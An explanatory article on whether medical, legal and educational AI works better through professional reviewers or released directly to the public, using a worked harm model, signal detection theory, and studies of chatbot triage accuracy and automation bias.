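# Releasing AI through professionals or straight to the public: how well clinicians, lawyers and teachers work as oversight

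## Two ways an AI model can reach the person it advises

An AI model that gives medical, legal or educational help can reach the person it advises through a professional or directly. A professional intermediary is a trained and usually licensed person who stands between the model and the person its output affects, such as a doctor, lawyer or teacher who consults the model and passes on what seems sound. In direct release, a company offers the model to end users with no professional in between. Regulators and AI companies often treat the professional as a safeguard and write rules on that assumption. How well this safeguard works depends on what the professional does with the model's output, which varies a great deal between arrangements.

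### One symptom, two routes

Suppose a 34-year-old woman notices that her left calf is sore and a little swollen. She went running two days ago, flew home from Singapore three days ago, and takes a combined contraceptive pill. Either a strained muscle or a clot in a deep vein could explain her symptoms. Long flights and the pill both make a clot more likely, and a clot can break loose and lodge in the lungs.

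If she goes to a doctor, the doctor asks about travel, medicines and earlier clots, and measures both calves. The doctor then asks an AI model about one-sided swelling after a long flight in a patient on the pill. The model returns possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The doctor weighs these against what the examination showed and orders a blood test and an ultrasound scan.

She may tell a chatbot that her calf hurts after a run and ask how long a strain takes to heal. The chatbot can answer that question correctly and still miss the clot. A good model will ask about swelling and recent travel, and OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports progress in training models to request missing context and recognise urgent cases. If she has connected her medical records, the model can also use her medication list. However, the flight is not in her records, and OpenAI warns that connected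 information may be incomplete or out of date.

If the chatbot sends her to a clinic unnecessarily, a doctor examines her and she has gone to an appointment she didn't need. If it wrongly tells her to rest, nobody else looks at the leg unless she changes her mind. Doctors call this second error under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the case requires. Direct release has no built-in check for it.

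The professional route also has a drawback, because a patient may wait a week for an appointment or never make one. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026), Katherine Goodman, an epidemiologist, and Daniel Morgan, a physician, want much more safety research on clinical AI, but they also call patient access in the United States "abysmal" and expect AI to improve it.

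### Five jobs

The doctor in this example does up to five different jobs:

- Frame the question. The doctor draws out the flight and the pill and turns "my calf hurts" into something the model can usefully answer.
- Check the answer. The doctor compares the output with medical knowledge and with the patient, whom the model has not examined.
- Approve the action. The scan, and any blood-thinning drug that follows, need a clinician's order.
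- Answer for the result. A doctor who wrongly sends her home may face a malpractice claim or a complaint to the licensing board.
- Qualify for access. A licence can open tools, or settings of a tool, that a company does not offer to the patient.

"Having a doctor involved" covers several jobs that can easily be separated, though people tend to speak of it as one thing. A doctor can approve a draft without checking it. A supervising physician can answer for a decision that he or she never saw. A well-built questionnaire can do some of the framing with no professional present.

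On the direct route, the user frames the question, judges the answer and decides whether to act. She also bears most of the risk. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that a doctor owes a patient professional duties backed by malpractice liability, whereas the use of a consumer chatbot is governed by a contract the company wrote.

When a model is released straight to the public, some of the professional checking moves to an earlier stage. OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that more than 260 physicians had commented on model outputs over 600,000 times across two years, and that it grades its health model against criteria that physicians wrote. Their input reaches far more users than any one doctor could. But the physicians are checking how the model tends to behave, and no physician reads the answer a particular user receives.

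Medicines are an older example of the same division of labour. A pharmacist may supply a prescription medicine only on the order of a licensed prescriber, who diagnoses the problem and authorises the treatment. With an over-the-counter medicine, the buyer does both, and the label, the dose limits and the choice of which drugs to sell this way replace part of the prescriber's work. Direct release of AI resembles over-the-counter sale in that respect, but the comparison is weaker for chatbots, because every packet of a painkiller carries the same label while a chatbot composes a new answer for each user. Epstein Becker Green draws a similar contrast with the health website WebMD, which showed every reader the same articles, and suggests that personal, conversational answers may lead people to trust the newer tools more.

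### Decision support and automation bias

The doctor who consults a model about the calf is using decision support, meaning software that gives a professional information, alerts or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. Clinics used such software long before chatbots existed, for example to warn prescribers that two drugs interact. On 6 January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, relaxed its requirements for these tools. Goodman and Morgan expect that many generative AI products, including ones that suggest diagnoses or take a patient's history, could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. They note that one of the agency's key criteria for leaving a tool outside device review is that its output be explainable and traceable.

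A clinician who can trace a recommendation can check it, but might not do so. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation with less checking than it needs. For example, a doctor with ten minutes left in an appointment might read "probable muscle strain" on the screen and not measure the other calf. Even a careful doctor could do this, because checking feels like wasted effort when the software has been right the last two hundred times, and the case where it is wrong may look much like the others. Goodman and Morgan write that a human checks the output of decision support "at least in theory".

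The handover from software to doctor can also fail. A long list of possible diagnoses may hide the dangerous one or prompt needless tests, and a short list may leave it out. Goodman and Morgan want trials of such details, including whether bullet points work better for doctors than a short summary, because the best format between two humans may not be the best between software and a human.

### Reviewers and verified users

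A professional's licence can matter to an AI company for two largely unrelated reasons. The professional can serve as a reviewer, who protects someone else from the model's mistakes, and as a verified user, whom the company trusts not to misuse the model.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets the rules for customers of its Claude models, allows both. It lists high-risk recommendations, including diagnosing a condition, changing a medication and advising an individual on a specific legal matter. A qualified person with authority to change such a recommendation must meaningfully review it before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, and a licence only where the law requires one for the underlying activity. In education, the list covers decisions such as admissions, misconduct findings and the grading of exams that determine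 graduation, but not ordinary tutoring. In the same policy, Anthropic invites users in cybersecurity and the life sciences to apply for verification programmes that adjust the model's safeguards.

When Anthropic admits a biologist to the life-sciences programme, it has decided that it can answer some questions from this person that it would block from a stranger. The biologist isn't checking the answers on anyone else's behalf. The two rules therefore need different evidence. Relying on reviewers would require knowing how many of the model's errors they catch, while giving verified users more access would require knowing whether the vetting keeps out people who would do harm and how many legitimate users it turns away. An excellent diagnostician might be a bad person to trust with dangerous biology, and a trustworthy researcher might miss half the errors in a drug chart. An argument that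 professionals "can handle" a capability therefore needs to specify whether they can catch the model's errors or can be trusted not to misuse its answers.

The two roles are easy to confuse because both can begin with a licence check. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a service for US physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists. To join, they supply a National Provider Identifier, the registration number of an American health care provider, and an outside firm verifies their licence. The service searches medical literature with citations, drafts referral letters and patient instructions, and helps clinicians earn continuing-education credits. Little of that looks dangerous for the public to use, and any adult can ask ordinary ChatGPT a clinical question. The check makes it likely that the person reading an answer is able to judge it, but cannot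 establish that they do. OpenAI leaves that to the clinicians, who remain responsible for all care decisions.

Reviewer rules are hard to apply when the user is also the patient. Anthropic's policy applies to anyone who submits inputs, including individuals on its own app. It exempts general information and explanations of a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given. The woman with the sore calf wants her symptoms interpreted, which is not exempt and is on the high-risk list. Anthropic does not explain how the review requirement applies to someone who asks on her own behalf. Under a literal reading, she would have to find a qualified reviewer before relying on the answer, which would defeat much of the purpose of asking.

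### Arrangements between the extremes

Between a doctor who consults a model and a patient alone with a chatbot lie several ways of dividing the five jobs.

The most cautious approach is to offer the tool only to professionals. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that doctors use to search medical research, reserves full access for health care professionals, according to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026). With this kind of tool, the clinician can keep all five jobs, including the framing, which happens before the model produces anything.

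In another arrangement, the AI drafts and a human approves. Anthropic offers health insurers a tool for prior authorisation, the step in which an insurer decides in advance whether to cover a treatment. Claude compares the coverage rules with the patient's record and proposes a decision for the insurer to review. The reviewer still has authority but starts from a finished proposal and has to find a reason to depart from it. In a clinical version, called asynchronous oversight, the AI talks to the patient alone, and a professional reviews and approves its conclusions before the patient receives them.

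An AI can also act first, with people auditing its work later or stepping in when something looks wrong. Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic, in which an AI renews prescriptions autonomously, works this way. Goodman and Morgan call this approach "human-on-the-loop" oversight and are uneasy about it, because a doctor sees a difficult case only if the AI recognises it as difficult. As of January 2026, they judged AI to be much worse at knowing when to ask for help than at solving diagnostic puzzles. Later audits can find errors that the AI never flagged, but by then the patient may have taken the drug.

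A developer can also release a model directly to the public. The largest current example in health is Health in ChatGPT, which launched in July 2026 for American adults on free and paid plans.

Real products often combine the two routes. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) compares five products. Amazon's assistant answers questions from a member's medical records but can also escalate to clinicians at One Medical, Amazon's primary-care chain. Verily, a sister company of Google, combines automated insights with recommendations from licensed providers who review the user's records. The label "consumer health AI" is therefore a poor guide to whether a professional sees the case.

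### Where things stand in late 2026

The large AI developers entered this market with two launches in the same week of January 2026. On 7 January OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and wellness apps. It opened to a small group of early users, with a waitlist, and was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI described it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

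Anthropic followed on 11 January with Claude for Healthcare. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the announcement addressed both consumers and organisations. Anthropic used the name for tools that serve health care providers, insurers and health technology companies. It also let paying individual subscribers in the United States connect their own health records, so that Claude could summarise their history, explain test results and prepare questions for an appointment. Athni and others apply the name to these consumer features as well, which has caused some confusion.

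Microsoft announced Copilot Health in March, also with a waitlist. OpenAI's general US release came on 23 July, one day after a lawsuit had sought to block it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026). By then, according to OpenAI, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health questions. OpenAI had also stopped keeping health in a separate space, after finding that more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside it. ChatGPT can now draw on connected health data in any conversation, with the user's permission. This is convenient, but it also means that personal medical advice can appear in a chat about recipes. An Android version followed in November (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*).

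Tools for clinicians have spread at the same time. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool* cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians said they use AI in their professional work, more than double the share in 2023. In mid-November, OpenAI added agents to its product for hospitals and other health organisations, as it announced in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. These agents carry out tasks across health care software.

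Some companies now bring material from the professional route to the public. On 15 November Apple released a study app that answers personal health questions with links to peer-reviewed research. Apple built it with OpenEvidence, which reserves its full service for professionals, and Apple's own technology puts the research into plain language. ABC News reports that the study will examine whether users understand and trust the answers, and whether the app helps them when they see their doctors.

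## When a reviewer reduces harm: the arithmetic

A doctor who reviews an AI model's answers prevents harm by catching wrong ones and causes harm by rejecting right ones. A good model gives many more right answers than wrong ones, so the doctor has many more chances to reject a right answer than to catch a wrong one. Simple arithmetic shows when the doctor does more good than harm, and what someone would have to measure to find out.

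### Harm on the two routes

Suppose many people bring a model questions like the one about the sore calf. Seven quantities determine how many of them come to harm:

- *e* is the model's error rate, the share of its answers that are wrong.
- *u* is the chance that a lay user acts on a wrong answer.
- *m* is the chance that a lay user misapplies a right answer.
- *d* is the professional's catch rate, the share of wrong answers that he or she notices and corrects.
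- *f* is the wrongful override rate, the share of right answers that the professional rejects or makes worse.
- *q* is the share of people who can get a professional.
- *n* is the harm rate among people who cannot get one and go without advice.

In direct release, a user comes to harm by acting on a wrong answer or by misapplying a right one. The harm per person is:

e·u + (1 − e)·m

On the other route, a patient comes to harm when the professional misses a wrong answer or spoils a right one, and people who cannot get a professional face the risks of going without. The harm per person is:

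q·[e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f] + (1 − q)·n

The formulas count all harms as equal. They also use the same model error rate for both routes, which favours direct release if doctors ask the model better questions than patients do.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. There are 1,000 people and a model that is wrong 5% of the time. Lay users act on 80% of wrong answers and never misapply a right one. The doctor catches 65% of wrong answers and wrongly overrides 3% of right ones, and everyone can see a doctor. The table starts from this case, and each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

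| Case | Harms with direct release | Harms through a professional |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong 5% of the time | 40 | 46 |
| The error rate falls to 1% | 8 | 33 |
| Lay users misapply 5% of right answers | 58 | 33 |
| Only 70% can get a professional, and 10% of the rest come to harm | 58 | 53 |

In the first case, lay users act on 40 of the 50 wrong answers. The doctor lets only 17.5 of them through on average, but also spoils 28.5 of the 950 right answers, for a total of 46 errors. Those 28.5 are only 3% of the right answers, but they outnumber the wrong answers the doctor misses because there are 19 right answers for every wrong one.

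When the model improves, direct release gains almost all the benefit. About 30 of the 33 harms in the second row come from the doctor's own overrides, and further progress in the model would not remove them. If everyone can get a professional and lay users never misapply a right answer, the professional reduces harm only when

(1 − e)·f < e·(u + d − 1)

The left side is the harm done when the professional spoils right answers. The right side is the number of errors the professional stops, excluding those that lay users would have ignored anyway. With the example's numbers, the doctor reduces harm if the model is wrong more than about 6% of the time. At a 1% error rate, the doctor would have to spoil fewer than one right answer in 200 to reduce harm.

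The third row reverses the result. A more accurate model doesn't help a user who misapplies a correct answer. If lay users misapply correct answers more often than the doctor overrides them, and the doctor catches more wrong answers than users would ignore, then release through the doctor causes less harm than direct release at every model error rate.

In the last row, the doctor's advantage nearly disappears. The 300 people without a doctor suffer about 30 harms, and the 700 with one suffer 23. If fewer than 64% of people could get a doctor, direct release would do less harm overall. A mixed arrangement, in which the 700 see a doctor and the other 300 use the model directly, does less harm than either, with a total of about 40. This holds only if the model doesn't draw people away from doctors they could have seen.

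Counting all harms equally is the most doubtful assumption. A missed clot can kill, while a needless scan wastes an afternoon and some money. In the first row, the doctor's review breaks even if a harm from a wrong answer counts about 1.3 times as much as a harm from a wrongful override. In the second row, it would have to count almost seven times as much. High stakes therefore favour review, though less than they seem to, because a doctor who wrongly overrides the AI may be dismissing a correct warning about a clot.

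The formulas also give harm per person, so total harm can rise if a cheaper service attracts more people. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals rise by half, even though each decision is safer.

An experiment with doctors and medical students produced the pattern in the first row. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants, over a third of them final-year medical students, to classify recorded heart sounds with an AI's recommendation. In the first block of ten recordings, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants' final answers were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better by copying the AI. Even if they caught none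 of its errors, they must have overridden at least 9% of its correct recommendations, three times the rate in the worked example. When the researchers then made the AI progressively worse, the participants' final answers were more accurate than the AI's recommendations, but less accurate than what participants achieved unaided.

Schlicker and colleagues conclude that oversight needs a stated standard of success, and they suggest two: the reviewed result beats the AI alone, or it at least matches the unaided human. Neither quite fits a company's choice of how to release a model, because the alternative to review is a patient using the model directly, who may ignore some bad advice and misapply some good advice.

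### Sensitivity and threshold

A reviewer who becomes more suspicious will catch more errors but also reject more right answers. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, measures how well a reviewer tells right answers from wrong ones separately from how suspicious they are. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI outputs.

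Suppose every answer leaves the doctor with some degree of suspicion. Wrong answers tend to arouse more of it than right ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations and usually written *d′* (different from the catch rate *d*). The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the doctor overrides the model. Training or better evidence can raise sensitivity, while an instruction to "be careful" may only move the threshold.

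If suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, the doctor in the example has a sensitivity of about 2.3. If the doctor lowers the threshold to meet a hospital's demand for an 85% catch rate, wrongful overrides rise from 3% to 11%, and at a 5% error rate the total rises from 46 harms to about 111. If the doctor instead raises the threshold until wrongful overrides fall below 1%, the catch rate drops to 43%, but the total falls to about 35 harms, fewer than under direct release. A catch rate is therefore little evidence of whether review helps unless the wrongful override rate is reported too. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives the extreme case of a checker who detects every error by rejecting everything.

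In that paper's mathematical model, sensitivity grows with the size of the error and with the square root of the evidence, so doubling sensitivity to a given error takes four times the evidence. The evidence comes from baseline information, human skill applied over several inspection steps, and automated checks. A doctor who measures both calves and asks about the flight is gathering such evidence, which takes time.

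Rare errors cause two further problems. One is that a larger share of the reviewer's overrides are wrong. At a 5% error rate, the doctor in the example makes about 33 justified overrides and 29 wrongful ones. At 1%, the same doctor, with the same skill, makes six or seven justified overrides and 30 wrongful ones. Automated checkers have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for fabricated citations, found that when about 2% of citations are fabricated, the best tools raise six to ten flags for each real fabrication they find.

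People also change their threshold when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, so that about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during screening. Because the setting changed too, rarity may not explain the whole gap.

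*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from laboratory studies of visual search, reported in 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. Feedback after every case enlarged the shift toward demanding more evidence, probably because it kept confirming that nothing was there. Effects were largest in small studies, so the pooled estimate may be too high. Searching an image differs from judging a paragraph of medical advice, so these studies can only suggest what happens when someone reviews a very accurate chatbot.

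Some of this shift is sensible. If all harms count equally and the model is wrong 1% of the time, the best threshold for the example's doctor catches only 19% of errors. The total is then about nine harms, compared with ten if nobody checked and eight with direct release, so the doctor is close to unnecessary. The shift becomes dangerous when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, because a reviewer who has adapted to hundreds of good answers may keep the same threshold. More accurate AI also raises the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant, according to work by Bastani and Cachon cited in *Flow-by-Flow*.

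Adding reviewers doesn't always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling several people's judgements usually reduced errors, but failed when targets were so rare that most individuals missed them, because the majority vote was then wrong too.

### Errors that reviewer and model share

A catch rate is an average over all of a model's errors, so it depends on which errors the model makes. A doctor can catch only the mistakes that he or she would not also make. If the doctor and the model both attribute the runner's calf problem to muscle strain, the doctor will miss the model's mistake. If they share every error, the catch rate is zero and the doctor can only add harm.

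*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) shows how a hospital could measure this overlap. In its invented example, clinicians and a model independently assess 1,000 cases. Only the clinicians are wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases, or half as many. Working on their own, the clinicians are right in 80% of the cases the model gets wrong, compared with about 90% if the errors were unrelated. That 80% is roughly a ceiling on the share of the model's errors they would catch as reviewers, and they would reach it only if they held to their own judgement after seeing the model's answer.

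Even systems built separately by different people rarely make unrelated errors. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and a doctor and a model can both get a hard case wrong for different reasons. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated in forecasting and, more weakly, in a set of social science studies. Prompting the models to reason differently from people mostly failed to change this.

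The most that review can add may therefore be small. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong and the humans right on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect use of human judgement could gain no more than 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone. Simply combining the two sets of judgements gained 0.4 points.

A reviewer and a model can also become less independent when one sees the other's answer. In a trial cited by Amoei and colleagues, the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. People also shift towards the model's answers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and found that those with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often,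 even when their overall accuracy rose. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would see an improvement and miss that its reviewers were correcting fewer of the AI's errors.

Agreement can mislead the reviewer too. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's opinion as independent confirmation of their own, even though the two rest on overlapping evidence. A doctor who did this would become more confident about the muscle strain for no good reason. Using an AI reviewer instead of a doctor doesn't remove the problem, especially if the same AI gave the original answer. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images, and each was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself.

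Shared errors can also keep a better model from reducing harm under review. The doctor in the earlier example catches about 33 of 50 errors. If an update removes 30 of those 33, the model's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, but the doctor's catch rate falls from 65% to about 13%, and 17 or 18 wrong answers still get through. With the wrongful overrides, the total is about 47 harms, almost the same as before, while harms from direct release fall from 40 to 16. Amoei and colleagues call this "complementarity drift" and want hospitals to repeat the audit after every major update.

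### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do it. They name four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can actually change the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough to recognise the risk and the action that would reduce it.
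- Self-control: the person can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly.

Most of these affect the catch rate in an obvious way. If an insurer ignores a reviewer's objections to proposed denials, the effective catch rate is zero, however many errors the reviewer notices. A reviewer who sees only the model's summary of a patient has low sensitivity. Intentions can affect the threshold. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let doubtful outputs stand.

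Sterz and colleagues equate the first three conditions with moral responsibility. If they are right, a clinic that gives a doctor 20 seconds per case cannot fairly hold the doctor responsible for what they miss.

Langer and colleagues focus on a narrower requirement, reliably detecting errors, and they count unfair outputs as errors. Someone must choose a standard of fairness before reviewers can check for unfair outputs, because two reviewers with different standards will disagree about which outputs are unfair.

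Neither paper specifies how good a reviewer has to be. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave that to the context, and they have to, because under the formulas the same reviewer can reduce harm with one model and increase it with another. Take a doctor who meets all four conditions, catches 65% of errors and wrongly overrides 3% of right answers. With a model that is wrong 10% of the time, this doctor would reduce harm from 80 to 62 per 1,000 people. With a model that is wrong 1% of the time, the doctor would raise it from 8 to 33, as long as lay users handle right answers well. Effectiveness therefore depends on the model and on what the patient would do otherwise, as well as on the reviewer. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), comes closer to this view by defining effective oversight as involvement that has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

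### False assurance

A rule that requires a human reviewer can do harm even when the reviewer helps. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that most evidence contradicts their central assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably. Worse, Green argued, the rules create a "false sense of security" that lets agencies adopt flawed systems and shifts blame to the frontline staff who operate them.

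The first part of this argument depends on the numbers. Much of Green's evidence comes from police and judges, who often can't check a prediction when they use it, whereas a doctor can examine a leg. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of its errors. But Green's criticism of one common remedy is convincing. Some official guidance treats frequent disagreement with the algorithm as a sign of meaningful oversight. If a model is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer overrides 5% of its answers, at least four in five of those overrides replace a correct answer.

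The argument about false assurance holds even if reviewers are fairly good. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time, and a regulator allows it only because a doctor will check every answer. The doctor cuts the harm from 160 per 1,000 people to 94. This apparent success still leaves more than twice the harm of giving the public the 5% model directly, and without the review requirement the regulator might have kept the worse model off the market.

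Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the vendors shifted the blame to the investigators, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Even if investigators caught nine in ten of its false matches, about 70% of the matches they accepted would still be false.

Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they show that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public would then review and approve the case. The demand for evidence is reasonable, but meeting it takes work. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and tests with real reviewers, which use a lot of resources. A checklist that confirms a hospital has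 appointed a reviewer cannot measure that reviewer's catch rate or wrongful override rate.

The tests also need many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital reject a model if it and the clinicians fail together more than 1.2 times as often as they would by chance. At the error rates in their example, a model and clinicians whose errors were unrelated would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. A hospital could spread the work out by planting known right and wrong answers among a reviewer's ordinary cases, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. That would measure both rates under normal working conditions, provided someone stops the planted answers before they reach a patient.

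## Asking the question: what is lost when patients describe their own case

The formulas in the previous section used the same model error rate for both routes. In practice the error rate depends on what the user types, and a patient may leave out the flight and the pill that a doctor would have asked about. Doctors call this questioning history-taking, and much of diagnosis depends on it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the one they finally accepted.

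### Ten imaginary illnesses

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known test of what happens when lay people describe symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The three doctors agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

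The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine they were the patient. They randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the level of care about equally well, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

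| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right level of care from the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Information disappeared at two points. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when they had the whole scenario. Users then left about half of those correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed 1.33, of which 39% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions.

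Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in seven of those, the user added symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, for example whether stress could be the cause, and one held back symptoms to test the model. The models also made mistakes. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Thirty conversations are too few to show how common each problem is.

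The runner with the sore calf doesn't mention her flight, and when a clot appears third in a list of possibilities, she doesn't take it seriously. A doctor could help at both points. But the study had no group that saw a doctor, so it shows a weakness of the direct route without measuring how much better the professional route would be.

The loss was also much smaller for choosing the level of care, the decision that matters most to safety. Even with the full scenario, the models chose wrongly in more than four out of ten cases, and involving a user raised the error rate by about 12 percentage points, so better descriptions alone would not have made these models safe to rely on.

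Two cheaper kinds of test failed to predict the results. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions had little relation to how well people did when using the models. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Its scores also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. A company that tests its health product only on exams and simulated patients could easily miss the problem.

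The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone with a real headache might describe it more or less carefully than they did. The models are also old, since Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. They call their results a lower bound on what newer models could do. According to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), OpenAI argues that it has since corrected some of the problems.

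### ChatGPT Health on prepared cases

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a newer product, without patients, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Between 9 and 11 January 2026, days after OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, they gave it 60 short written cases. These came from 30 scenarios, each presented once with only symptoms and history and once with added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. The researchers ran each case in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative played the symptoms down. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

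ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (52%). News coverage focused on this figure, but the system also recommended a doctor's visit for nearly two-thirds of the patients who could have stayed at home.

The 52% comes from only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified rising carbon dioxide as an early warning but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a further check later in January, it gave the right answer in all 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that most of the variations hardly changed the output, so the researchers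 had not really tested the model 960 times. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT Health could miss a developing emergency, but it gives no usable estimate of how often.

When someone close to the patient made light of the symptoms, the odds that the recommendation changed were 11.7 times as high. This happened only in "edge cases", where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. The share of changed recommendations in these cases rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care, but only three of the 480 responses to edge cases fell below the level that the physicians considered safe. A suspected deep vein clot was one of the edge cases, so the runner might get less urgent advice if she wrote that her partner thinks she has just overdone it. In this test, such advice was usually still acceptable.

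Adding test results and examination findings made more difference. ChatGPT Health's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9%, mainly because it sent fewer people with minor problems to a doctor. It did no better on emergencies. A doctor can get these findings during a visit, but a patient at home can usually report only symptoms.

The product was meant to automatically show suicidal users a banner linking to a crisis line, but the banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. It appeared less reliably when the patient described a method, even though a clinician would treat that as more serious.

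### The dispute over exam-style prompts

The prompts in this test told the model to answer with a single letter, to rely only on the information in the message, and to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) blame these instructions for much of the result. They tested five newer models on 17 of their own cases, both with the exam-style rules and as ordinary messages from a patient. Accuracy was 63.6% with the rules and 70.1% without them.

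The effect was much larger in the asthma case. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in four of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Letter answers can evidently make some models' advice look worse than it is.

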